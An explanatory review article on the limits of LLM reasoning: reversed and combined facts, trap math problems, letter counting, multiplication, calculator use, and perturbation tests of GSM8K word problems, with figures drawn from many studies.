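Golovneva and colleagues argue that adding more ordinary text would not be enough because of Zipf's law, under which a few words and names are extremely common and most are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact appears ten times in the training data, and that writers mention the celebrity before the parent nine times out of ten. The chance that all ten mentions put the celebrity first is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A larger collection of text would include more mentions of that fact, but it would also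 add many new facts with only ten mentions each.

In April 2026, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examined how the reversal curse relates to training in both directions.

### Joining two facts silently

The table of scores also explains why a model may be unable to combine two facts. Suppose it learns from one text that B follows A and from another that C follows B. Training raises the score for B in row A and the score for C in row B, but leaves the score for C in row A unchanged, so the model can't get from A to C in one step. If it writes down B first, B becomes part of its input, and row B leads to C. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis of one-layer transformers, which struggle to get from A to C unless they write out B first.

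A large model has many layers, so it could in principle look up B in the earlier layers and C in the later ones without writing anything. Researchers call each lookup a hop. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for this process in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. They found strong evidence that models do this internally for some types of relation. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second.

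However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly answer "the United States" without retrieving the year, 1984, just because that country often appears in texts about her.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that makes such shortcuts much less likely. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They also excluded cases in which a model still answered correctly after they removed the person or place from the question. Then they measured how often each model combined two facts correctly when it could state both separately. Without these precautions, the average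 score was about three times as high, so earlier studies may have overestimated this ability considerably.

GPT-4o answered only 7.6% of the combined questions correctly when it had to respond immediately, but 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the 41 models at answering immediately, with 8.4%.

GPT-4o's results varied widely by type of question. When the connecting fact was a country, as in "What is the national anthem of the country where this university is located?", the model joined the facts silently 84.5% of the time. When it was a year, the figure was 5.7%. Years connect the two facts in 6,975 of the 7,232 test questions, or 96%, and countries in only 166. The average therefore mostly reflects performance on questions connected by years, and the same model could have scored much higher on a test with a different mixture. Yang and colleagues speculate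 that models do better with countries because facts about a country appear together more often in the training text.

A model can sometimes combine facts silently without a shortcut. The researchers could inspect all the training data of OLMo, a small open model, and follow its progress through 557 saved versions. They found 110 cases in which it learned both separate facts and probably wasn't guessing. In 13 of these it also answered the combined question correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning the separate facts, even though the starting point and the answer never appeared together in its training data.

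The jump from 7.6% to 92.8% is also relevant to the dispute over chains of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the meaning of the written steps is incidental. Yang and colleagues suggest that here the model benefits mainly from writing the connecting fact, such as "1984", so the step's content would matter. They did not test this by replacing the steps with dots or irrelevant text, as other researchers have done on other tasks.

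### Three grandfathers

Song and colleagues use a family puzzle to illustrate the failure to join facts. John is the father of Paul, and Paul is the father of Ben. The prompt also describes two other families with the same structure, in which the grandsons are Mark and Max. When asked whose grandfather John is, the model gives Ben a probability of 33%, Mark 32% and Max 31%.

The review credits this example to the paper that introduced OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark. That looks like a mistake, because the puzzle closely matches those in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* by Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They gave such puzzles to three small models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models solved the puzzles when the prompt described one family, but guessed among the candidates when it described more than one. The prompt contains all the facts, so the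 difficulty can't come from retrieving them from the weights.

To find out why the models guessed, Guo and colleagues trained a tiny three-layer transformer on puzzles with five chains each. At first it also guessed, and they worked out how. In the family example, Ben, Mark and Max appear only as sons, while Paul, Tom and Joe appear as both sons and fathers. A network can find the three grandsons by cancelling out the names that appear in both roles, but this doesn't identify which grandson is John's.

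After about 800 training steps, the tiny network abruptly changed its method and soon reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer linked each son to his father, the second found John's son, and the third found that man's son. The larger models also learned to ignore the other families after very little fine-tuning.

A very small transformer can learn to avoid this failure, so it is not a limit of transformers themselves. But a model reasoning silently by this method can only make a limited number of hops, because it needs one layer for each hop plus one to begin with, and its number of layers is fixed. A model that writes down each result can start the next hop with a fresh pass through the whole network.

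### The tangent of a right angle

The wording of the questions about years and countries indicates which facts the model needs. In *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied problems in which nothing in the question indicates the second piece of knowledge needed. Song and colleagues use one of these problems as an example.

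A triangle XYZ has a right angle at X, with XY = 24 and YZ = 25. By Pythagoras's theorem, XZ = √(25² − 24²) = 7. The tangent of an acute angle in a right-angled triangle is the opposite side divided by the adjacent one, so tan Y = 7/24. A model produces this answer correctly, and also the correct answer that tan 90° does not exist, because the tangent is the sine divided by the cosine and cos 90° = 0.

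When asked for tan X in the same triangle, the model gives 24/7, which is the tangent of Z, the third angle. The correct answer is that tan X is undefined, because X is the right angle. The model evidently followed the usual procedure for such exercises and produced a plausible ratio of two sides, without connecting X with the 90° it had just been given.

Zhao and colleagues tested models on 155 sets of three problems. Each set had an ordinary problem, a version of it with a trap added, and a question about the concept behind the trap. Some traps were contradictions, such as a request for an integer solution to x² + x = 3, which has none. Others broke common sense, such as a question about drawing five cards of different suits from a standard pack.

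If a model solves 70% of the ordinary problems and 90% of the concept questions, and the two kinds of success are independent, it has both pieces of knowledge for 63% of the traps. The fourth column below gives the product of the two rates as a rough benchmark for the scores.

| | Ordinary problem | Concept question | Both, if independent | Trap problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.3% | 90.0% | 63% | 36.0% |
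| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 93.9% | 70% | 19.4% |
| o1-preview, through the programming interface | 88.3% | 96.2% | 85% | 38.1% |
| o1-preview, through the website | 87.5% | 92.3% | 81% | 67.7% |
| Undergraduates | 97.6% | not tested | – | 83.8% |

Every model fell well short of the benchmark, which is good evidence that they had knowledge they didn't use. Zhao and colleagues conclude that slower reasoning helps o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but their results support this only for the website version. The programming interface version was barely better than GPT-4, and the scores don't explain why the two versions differ so much.

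The test also measures how willing a model is to challenge a question, since a student or a model might well notice that something is odd and still give the number that the exercise seems to call for. When the researchers warned that a problem might have no solution, GPT-4's score on the traps rose from about 36% to 50%, and Claude 3 Opus's rose from 19% to 41%. People's score rose from 83.8% to 95.1% after those who had missed a trap got the same warning and another try.

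The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. GPT-4 marked the answers, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them instead, GPT-4's score on the traps was 24.5%. The human result comes from 43 science and engineering students at leading universities, who each answered only one trap problem. The set includes only traps that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least once in five attempts, so it is harder for models than a random selection would be.

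Training one small model on 1,000 such problems raised its score on the traps from 6% to 29% but lowered its score on ordinary problems from 41% to 33%. The researchers did not establish why the second score fell, but one possibility is that the model learned to treat some ordinary problems as traps.

### The practical cost of storing facts in weights

All the models tested in this section came out in 2024 or earlier, so these experiments can't show how often the models of 2026 fail. The explanations suggest that a model that learns by predicting the next token should still have trouble reversing a fact that its training data gave in only one order, unless its developers added the other order. Written reasoning should still help a model answer questions that require two stored facts, since it can write down the first result and use it to look up the second.

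Writing out steps helps less with a reversed fact, because there may be no intermediate step to write. A reasoning model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, which is the direction it has learned. This would work only if the list included Tom Cruise. A model with a search engine can much more easily find a page about Pfeiffer, which puts the answer in its prompt.

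The same difference matters to a company that wants a model to answer questions about its own documents. Suppose a maintenance manual says that error code E42 means the pump has overheated. If the company fine-tunes a model on the manual, the model might not be able to tell an engineer which code appears when the pump overheats. If the company's software instead finds the relevant page and puts it in the prompt, the order in which the sentence gives the code and the fault should hardly matter. GPT-3 scored close to zero on reversed questions about facts it had learned by fine-tuning, and close to 100% when similar facts were in the prompt.

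Storing facts in weights also makes them hard to correct. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier research in which editing a fact in one direction left the other direction unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out a similar risk with combined facts. If a model has learned "the birthplace of the company's chief executive" as a separate association, changing who the chief executive is won't update the birthplace. A database that stores each fact once and looks it up from either end would need only one correction. This is a practical argument for the kind of hybrid Marcus favours, although giving an LLM access to a database or a search engine already provides part of it.

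Anyone testing what a model knows should therefore ask in more than one way. A model that can't answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" may still have the fact in its weights and be able to answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" Even a right answer to the second question doesn't show that the model can use the fact elsewhere. Varying the question is especially important for obscure facts, which are the most likely to appear in only one order in training data.

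Yang and colleagues note that reasoning inside the network is harder to monitor than reasoning in text. The weakness in silent reasoning therefore makes monitoring easier, because when a model has to write down an intermediate fact to reach its answer, a person or a program can check it.

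## Counting and multiplication

A language model may also have to retrieve the spelling of a word from its weights. Someone counting the r's in "strawberry" can look at the letters, but a model receives tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and give the network three numbers, such as 496, 675 and 15717. The model can't tell from the number 15717 alone that "berry" contains two r's, so it must have learned this in training. It must then add those two to the one r in "str".

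Tokenizers give common letter sequences their own tokens, so each token hides more letters from the model in ordinary text than in random strings. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports an average of 3.17 characters per token in English and 1.89 in random strings. Models still learn a lot about spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), the open model LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of a large set of its own tokens perfectly, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86%. All the models tested became less reliable towards the end of a token.

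Results in *See the Text* (2025) suggest that hidden letters in tokens are only part of the reason models miscount. A small model that also processes images counted letters correctly 57.99% of the time when it received ordinary tokens and 63.83% when it received pictures of the text, which show the letters. The gain was small, though reading from a picture brings difficulties of its own.

### Counting without a running total

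People count more than a few objects by keeping a running total and adding one for each object. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) point out in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence, however many objects there are. Unless it writes out its steps, it has to count the objects more or less at once. Self-attention is badly suited to this because it computes averages.

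*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer layer with no information about position produces the same output for the sequences "a b a" and "a b a a b a", although the second has twice as many a's. If the layer gives every item equal weight, the average is two thirds "a" and one third "b" in both cases. Real models do have information about position, so they could in principle work out the sequence's length and multiply the proportion by it to get the count.

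The network must also keep different items apart. It represents each token by a list of d numbers, where d is the embedding dimension. With d = 3, it could use (1, 0, 0) for "a", (0, 1, 0) for "b" and (0, 0, 1) for "c". The average for "a a b c" is then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying by four gives the right counts of 2, 1 and 1. With d = 2, only two tokens can have fully separate directions. If "c" is (0.7, 0.7), ten c's add up to (7, 7), and a network that uses the first number as the count of a's will output seven for a text that has none.

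Yehudai and colleagues proved that this method can count perfectly when d is at least as large as the vocabulary size m. Once m is twice d or more, it must go wrong on some inputs. They also proved a more general result. Suppose two tokens, x and y, have very similar lists of numbers. One text consists of N copies of x, another consists of N copies of y, and the question each time is how often x occurs. The network has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a difference of about N in its answer. For at least one such text, its error is at least

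N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where K measures how much the network can magnify a difference between inputs, and R is the maximum size of a token's list of numbers, treated as a vector.

For models of realistic size, this is a weak limit. With d = 4,096 and m = 128,000, typical of a mid-sized open model, and K and R both equal to 1, the formula rules nothing out until N reaches about 700. A network with many layers can have a far larger K. The theorem therefore shows that accurate counting over a large vocabulary can require large weights, but it doesn't prove that LLMs can't count. Yehudai and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to find a stable solution with such large weights.

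Their experiments support the argument, at least in small models. They trained transformers with embedding dimensions of 16, 32 and 64, and the errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Larger dimensions and extra layers delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Yehudai and colleagues also asked four existing models, with two to four billion parameters, to answer immediately. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose developers trained them heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better. All four are transformers, so training data probably explains much of the difference. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the architecture. That is plausible, but tests on four small models can't establish it, and the researchers leave the largest models to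 future work.

Writing out the count can in principle avoid both problems. A model that writes "s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1" turns each letter into a separate token and keeps the running total in its input, but it still has to track its position. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step, it inserted items that weren't in the sequence and sometimes reported the output of code it had never run.

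By late 2025 the leading models could answer the strawberry question, but they still failed on small variations of it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots of such failures by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini from that November. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when the word had an extra r and the question had an added parenthesis. The screenshots were selected, so they don't show how common the errors were. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would make it useless as a test.

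Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested models more systematically by finding the largest size up to which they get every problem right. Sato asked GPT-5.2 whether strings of 0s and 1s contained an even or odd number of 1s. It was right about all 30 strings of up to four digits, but answered "odd" for 11000. It also accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of brackets. GPT-5.2 had to answer these questions immediately, but the version that reasons first often made the bracket mistake too.

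GPT-5.2 was a few weeks old at the time, so these results support Marcus's claim about "the latest" systems better than most of the review does. A single mistake is enough to set Sato's limit, so the results don't show that the error rate is high.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

Multiplication also requires a model to combine many pieces into one total. The table shows each step of 47 × 86 = 4,042, column by column from the right.

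| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last digit needs only one product. The tens digit needs two products and a carry, and the hundreds digit depends on everything to its right through the carry. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, the total in column k is

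tₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋,

and the digit written is the remainder after dividing tₖ by 10. The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two four-digit numbers, the columns need 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, so most of the work falls in the middle.

In theory, the first digit of a product depends on all the others, but rounding is usually enough to find it. Rounding 47 × 86 to 50 × 90 gives 4,500, which starts with the right digit. Rounding can fail when a small change in the factors changes the first digit, as it does between 316 × 316 (99,856) and 317 × 317 (100,489).

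Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two open models on up to 64,800 three- to five-digit multiplication problems. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% for the middle digits, the same as random guessing. They conclude that the models learn shortcuts that use as few digits as possible and never learn the multiplication algorithm.

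Models without this special training can miss even the last digit. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, gave Llama 2 two worked examples and asked for 592 × 392, which is 232,064. The model predicted the first digit correctly and with high confidence, perhaps because it had approximated the problem as 600 × 400. The last digit requires only 2 × 2, but the model predicted 4 in about 20% of samples. At that point it most often predicted that the answer had already ended, so it seems to have got the length wrong as well.

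When multiplying five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 model assigned the correct last digit an average probability of 13%. This rose to 43% when Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits of the answer. Those digits don't affect the last one, so the model can't simply have been multiplying the last digits of the two numbers. The models that Deng and colleagues trained did learn the last digit, which suggests that Llama 2's general training text simply contained too little multiplication.

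Accuracy also depends on how much work a problem involves. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits predicted accuracy well. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16 and 4,827 × 3,196 scores 64. The way the numbers are written matters too, at least for older models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 46% of three-digit problems written in digits but only 17% when the numbers were in words with alternating capitals.

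### Can a transformer learn to multiply?

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, discussed MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It solved 85.16% of five-digit multiplication problems, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT, but it did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus pointed out that a pocket calculator would score 100% at every length. He concluded that LLMs do better on problems that resemble their training examples and "never" arrive at the algorithm itself.

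Later work shows that this is too strong as a claim about transformers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% of the answers completely right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. A two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers first included the written steps of the calculation in its training data, then gradually removed them until it could answer without writing any steps.

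Bai and colleagues found that the attention mechanism in the successful network's first layer took one digit from each number at a time and stored information about their product. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network with ordinary training learned the easy digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. It was stuck at a point where small adjustments to its weights no longer improved its predictions of those four.

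The researchers then trained another two-layer network without any written steps, but added a penalty for failing to predict the running total in each column (42, 84 and 40 in the example above). Accuracy rose to 99%, which shows that the architecture can represent the calculation but ordinary training had not produced it. However, the result covers numbers of only one length, while a pupil who has learned long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length.

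Bai and colleagues explain the failure by the need to combine information from distant positions. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to how the problem is laid out, since a pupil doing long multiplication handles only two digits and a carry at a time. The paper's own model succeeded with a different layout, but five alternatives, including a transformer and Mamba, a network that does not rely on attention, failed with that same layout. The layout therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the architecture seems to matter too.

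The way numbers are represented in a model's input also greatly affects its accuracy. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained a small transformer on arithmetic using several number representations. It got 29.0% of multiplications right when ordinary tokens split the numbers into chunks, 78.4% with one token per digit, and 97.8% when each number was a single token containing its binary digits. The binary version lost its advantage when training did not progress from easy problems to hard ones.

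Some evidence also suggests that larger models rely less on memory. Sato compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured how closely their accuracy on a problem followed related frequencies in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. The second-largest model gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, but the correct answer is 986. The last digit is right and the tens are off by two, as if the model had followed the multiplication procedure and made a carrying error. This fits poorly with the view that models only match patterns, though a plausible carrying error is weak evidence of what happened inside the network.

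### Current models with and without written steps

Kreitner and colleagues also tested commercial and open models on 500 multiplication problems, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. They told the models not to use tools. The table gives the share of exact answers and the average number of tokens written per problem.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Tokens | Long reasoning | Tokens |
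|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 22 | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

Long reasoning helped every model and closed most of the gap between GPT-5's accuracy and a calculator's, but GPT-5 used over 400 times as many tokens. The two Gemini models receive numbers one digit at a time, a format that helped the small transformer, but they did worse than the others with long reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

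Immediate answers can be very reliable on smaller numbers. In Sato's test, GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products right when neither number was above 126. Its first failure was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414, getting only the middle digit wrong.

### Does using a calculator count?

A model that can use tools can avoid most of this by writing a line of code. Outside software does the multiplication, and the result goes into the prompt. Sato notes that a system with a calculator might have no upper limit, and Yehudai and colleagues think that models need code or similar tools to count reliably. On this view, the model's reasoning lies in recognizing that a problem calls for 127 × 82, and leaving the multiplication to software is like an engineer using a calculator, which few people would criticize.

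Kreitner and colleagues take the opposite view and call both tools and long chains of thought "crutches". They object partly because a model that has to wait for a calculator can't use the intermediate numbers within a single pass through the network, and because each call takes time and can go wrong. Song and colleagues worry that reliance on tools is overshadowing research into the models' own arithmetic.

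The comparison with people also has a weak point. Most adults who use a calculator could do the same calculation on paper, so they know what the machine is doing for them. A model that calls a calculator may not have a method of its own, and a correct answer doesn't show whether it does.

But some uses of tools require the model to know the method. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained Mamba and an older kind of network, the LSTM, to use tools while following the steps of column addition. After training on five-digit numbers, the models added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The network itself had to carry out the procedure, and it did so on numbers far longer than those in its examples. Marcus says a system with a real rule should be able to do this.

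In the 2023 post, Marcus wrote that "some kind of hybrid may well work" and that LLMs "on their own" remain stuck. An LLM with a calculator is a simple hybrid, so its success doesn't refute him. His critics can reply that hardly anyone needs to use an LLM on its own. Much of this dispute is about which system to judge, and a test score means little unless readers know whether the model had tools.

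People who rely on the answers also need the model to actually use the tool. Sato warns that a model may do a small multiplication itself because it looks easy, and get it wrong. The user might not notice the error, even after estimating the answer and checking its last digit. Rounding 127 × 82 to 130 × 80 gives 10,400, which is close to both the right answer and GPT-5.2's wrong one, and both answers end in 4. A developer can reduce this risk by sending every multiplication to a calculator, but the model still has to choose the right numbers to multiply, which is the harder part of a word problem.

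## Word problems with altered numbers and irrelevant details

Solving a word problem requires reading it closely enough to pick out the right numbers, and researchers test this skill by rewriting problems that models already solve. Suppose a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. There are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 bouncy balls. Someone who understands why can also solve the problem with 70 toys, with marbles instead of balls, or with an added remark about the child's shoe size. A perturbation test makes changes like these and compares scores before and after. A solver who works from the problem's structure should do equally well if that structure stays the same, but one who has memorised the question or matched it to a similar one may not.

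A lower score can have other explanations, though. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an added remark can change how a reader interprets the question. Scores also vary by chance, and even a steady solver rarely scores exactly the same on two sets of questions. Much of the argument about these tests is over which explanation applies.

Two of the best-known tests are based on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic.

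### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions, which they gave to 25 models. The researchers, most of whom work at Apple, also made a version that adds a clause to each question without changing the answer. These are the scores for six of the models.

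| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Phi-2 and Gemma 2, both small open models, lost about 12 and 8 points when only the names and numbers changed. Scores also varied more when the numbers changed than when the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. That is close to Marcus's view that neural networks approximate rules from examples. But GPT-4o's score hardly moved, and o1-mini's went up slightly, so this part of the experiment supports the theory only for some of the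 weaker models.

Even there, some of the drops could be chance. If a model solves 80% of such questions in the long run, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 questions, so any score from about 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. Averaging over the 50 new sets removes most of this noise, but it remains in the score on the single original set.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied this reasoning to the published scores. They found no statistically significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better. When they compared seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

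Two of those four significant results may not be real. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, five base models have exactly the same score and spread on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. The two affected results are for Llama 3 8B, whose base version supposedly rose from 61% to 74.6%, and Gemma 7B, which supposedly fell from 50% to 25.6%.

The new questions may also have been harder. In the toy problem, the original total was 62, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their accuracy on this one problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 4.5 points. Its actual drop across all the templates was 5.9 points. For Llama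 3 8B, the estimated loss was under one point.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked Gemma 2 9B's written solutions for arithmetic errors. The model got 98.9% of its calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations and the errors are independent, the model should complete 95.7% of the original problems and 93.4% of the new ones without an arithmetic error. That 2.3-point difference is less than a third of the model's actual drop in accuracy.

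They also dispute the statistics. A pupil who has mastered primary-school mathematics but not secondary-school mathematics will score 10 out of 20 every time on a test with ten questions of each kind. Assuming that the pupil has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would wrongly predict that the score varies. They think a solver who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so any variation is a bad sign. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable when names change, but when numbers change it leaves little room for ordinary slips, which people make too.

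A later reanalysis with better data, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), reran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants to account for differences in difficulty between questions. Eight models showed a significant change. The researchers then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so that every extra digit adds one to the total. The new questions contained larger numbers, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after adjusting for this.

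The remaining models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, did significantly worse on the new questions only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two cases to patterns learned in training. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when they asked for a different layout. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, especially with only 100 original questions, but the evidence is too mixed to support a conclusion about LLMs in general. All 20 models were also small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

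Making the problems longer gave clearer results. One question in the original study asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The answer is $31. A harder version adds a further cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes it $24, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. With both additions, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. It still got 97.1% of its calculations right. At that rate, 79% of problems would be free of calculation errors even if each took eight calculations, so most of its failures must have come from setting the problem up wrongly. GPT-4o's score fell only from 94.9% to 88.0%, and o1-preview's did not fall.

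### Details that don't matter

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, left the numbers alone and inserted one irrelevant sentence. They started with 100 GSM8K problems that at least one prompting method could solve, and produced about 58,000 altered versions. In one of the originals, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. (This would make him 14 when Claire was born, which gives an idea of how artificial the sentences can be.)

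Codex, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, solved 95% of the original problems with a chain of thought, but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model had Maria buying soap every ten months, put the cost for that period at $80, and multiplied by twelve to get $960.

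Some of the fall from 95% probably comes from the choice of problems. A model that solves a difficult problem partly by luck may fail on the next attempt even if the problem hasn't changed. Codex scored just 6% on a stricter measure, which counted a problem as solved only if the model got every altered version right. But each problem in the sample had about 40 versions, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 40 only 13% of the time.

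Codex could usually produce the right answer. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems. An instruction that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the model's score from 72.4% to 77.8%. If the model had used the extra sentence only because it treated everything in a question as relevant, this instruction should have helped more.

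Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. They don't compare people and models on the same questions, so it is hard to know how unusual a 23-point fall is.

The irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic caused much larger drops in accuracy. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini solved 83.7% of the full GSM8K test but only 18.0% of the questions with an added clause. Ivanova and colleagues, who had found little effect from changing names and numbers, confirmed that every model did significantly worse with the added clauses.

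A careful reader might also hesitate over the small kiwis, because people don't usually mention a detail in a short question unless it matters. Perhaps Oliver wants to count only the good ones. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total, and the task is to work out how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

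Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. A person would probably learn quickly to ignore such clauses, but Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A reasonable misreading of the question is therefore unlikely to fully explain small models' errors.

Added clauses that are not truly irrelevant may explain much more of the problem in stronger models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of Apple's study in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. The models' scores fell about as much on these as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only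 117. The models' scores fell by zero to two points on those 117 questions, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers" by officials, which plainly could change the score. An approved clause mentions a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more when the customer is buying fewer. A model still has to rule out the discount, so not all the approved questions were trivial.

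GPT-4o's result is the most informative of the three because *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used a version from August 2024. The model had not improved since the original study, so its drop in accuracy must have nearly disappeared because of the choice of irrelevant clauses. This weakens the claim that irrelevant details generally make LLMs fail.

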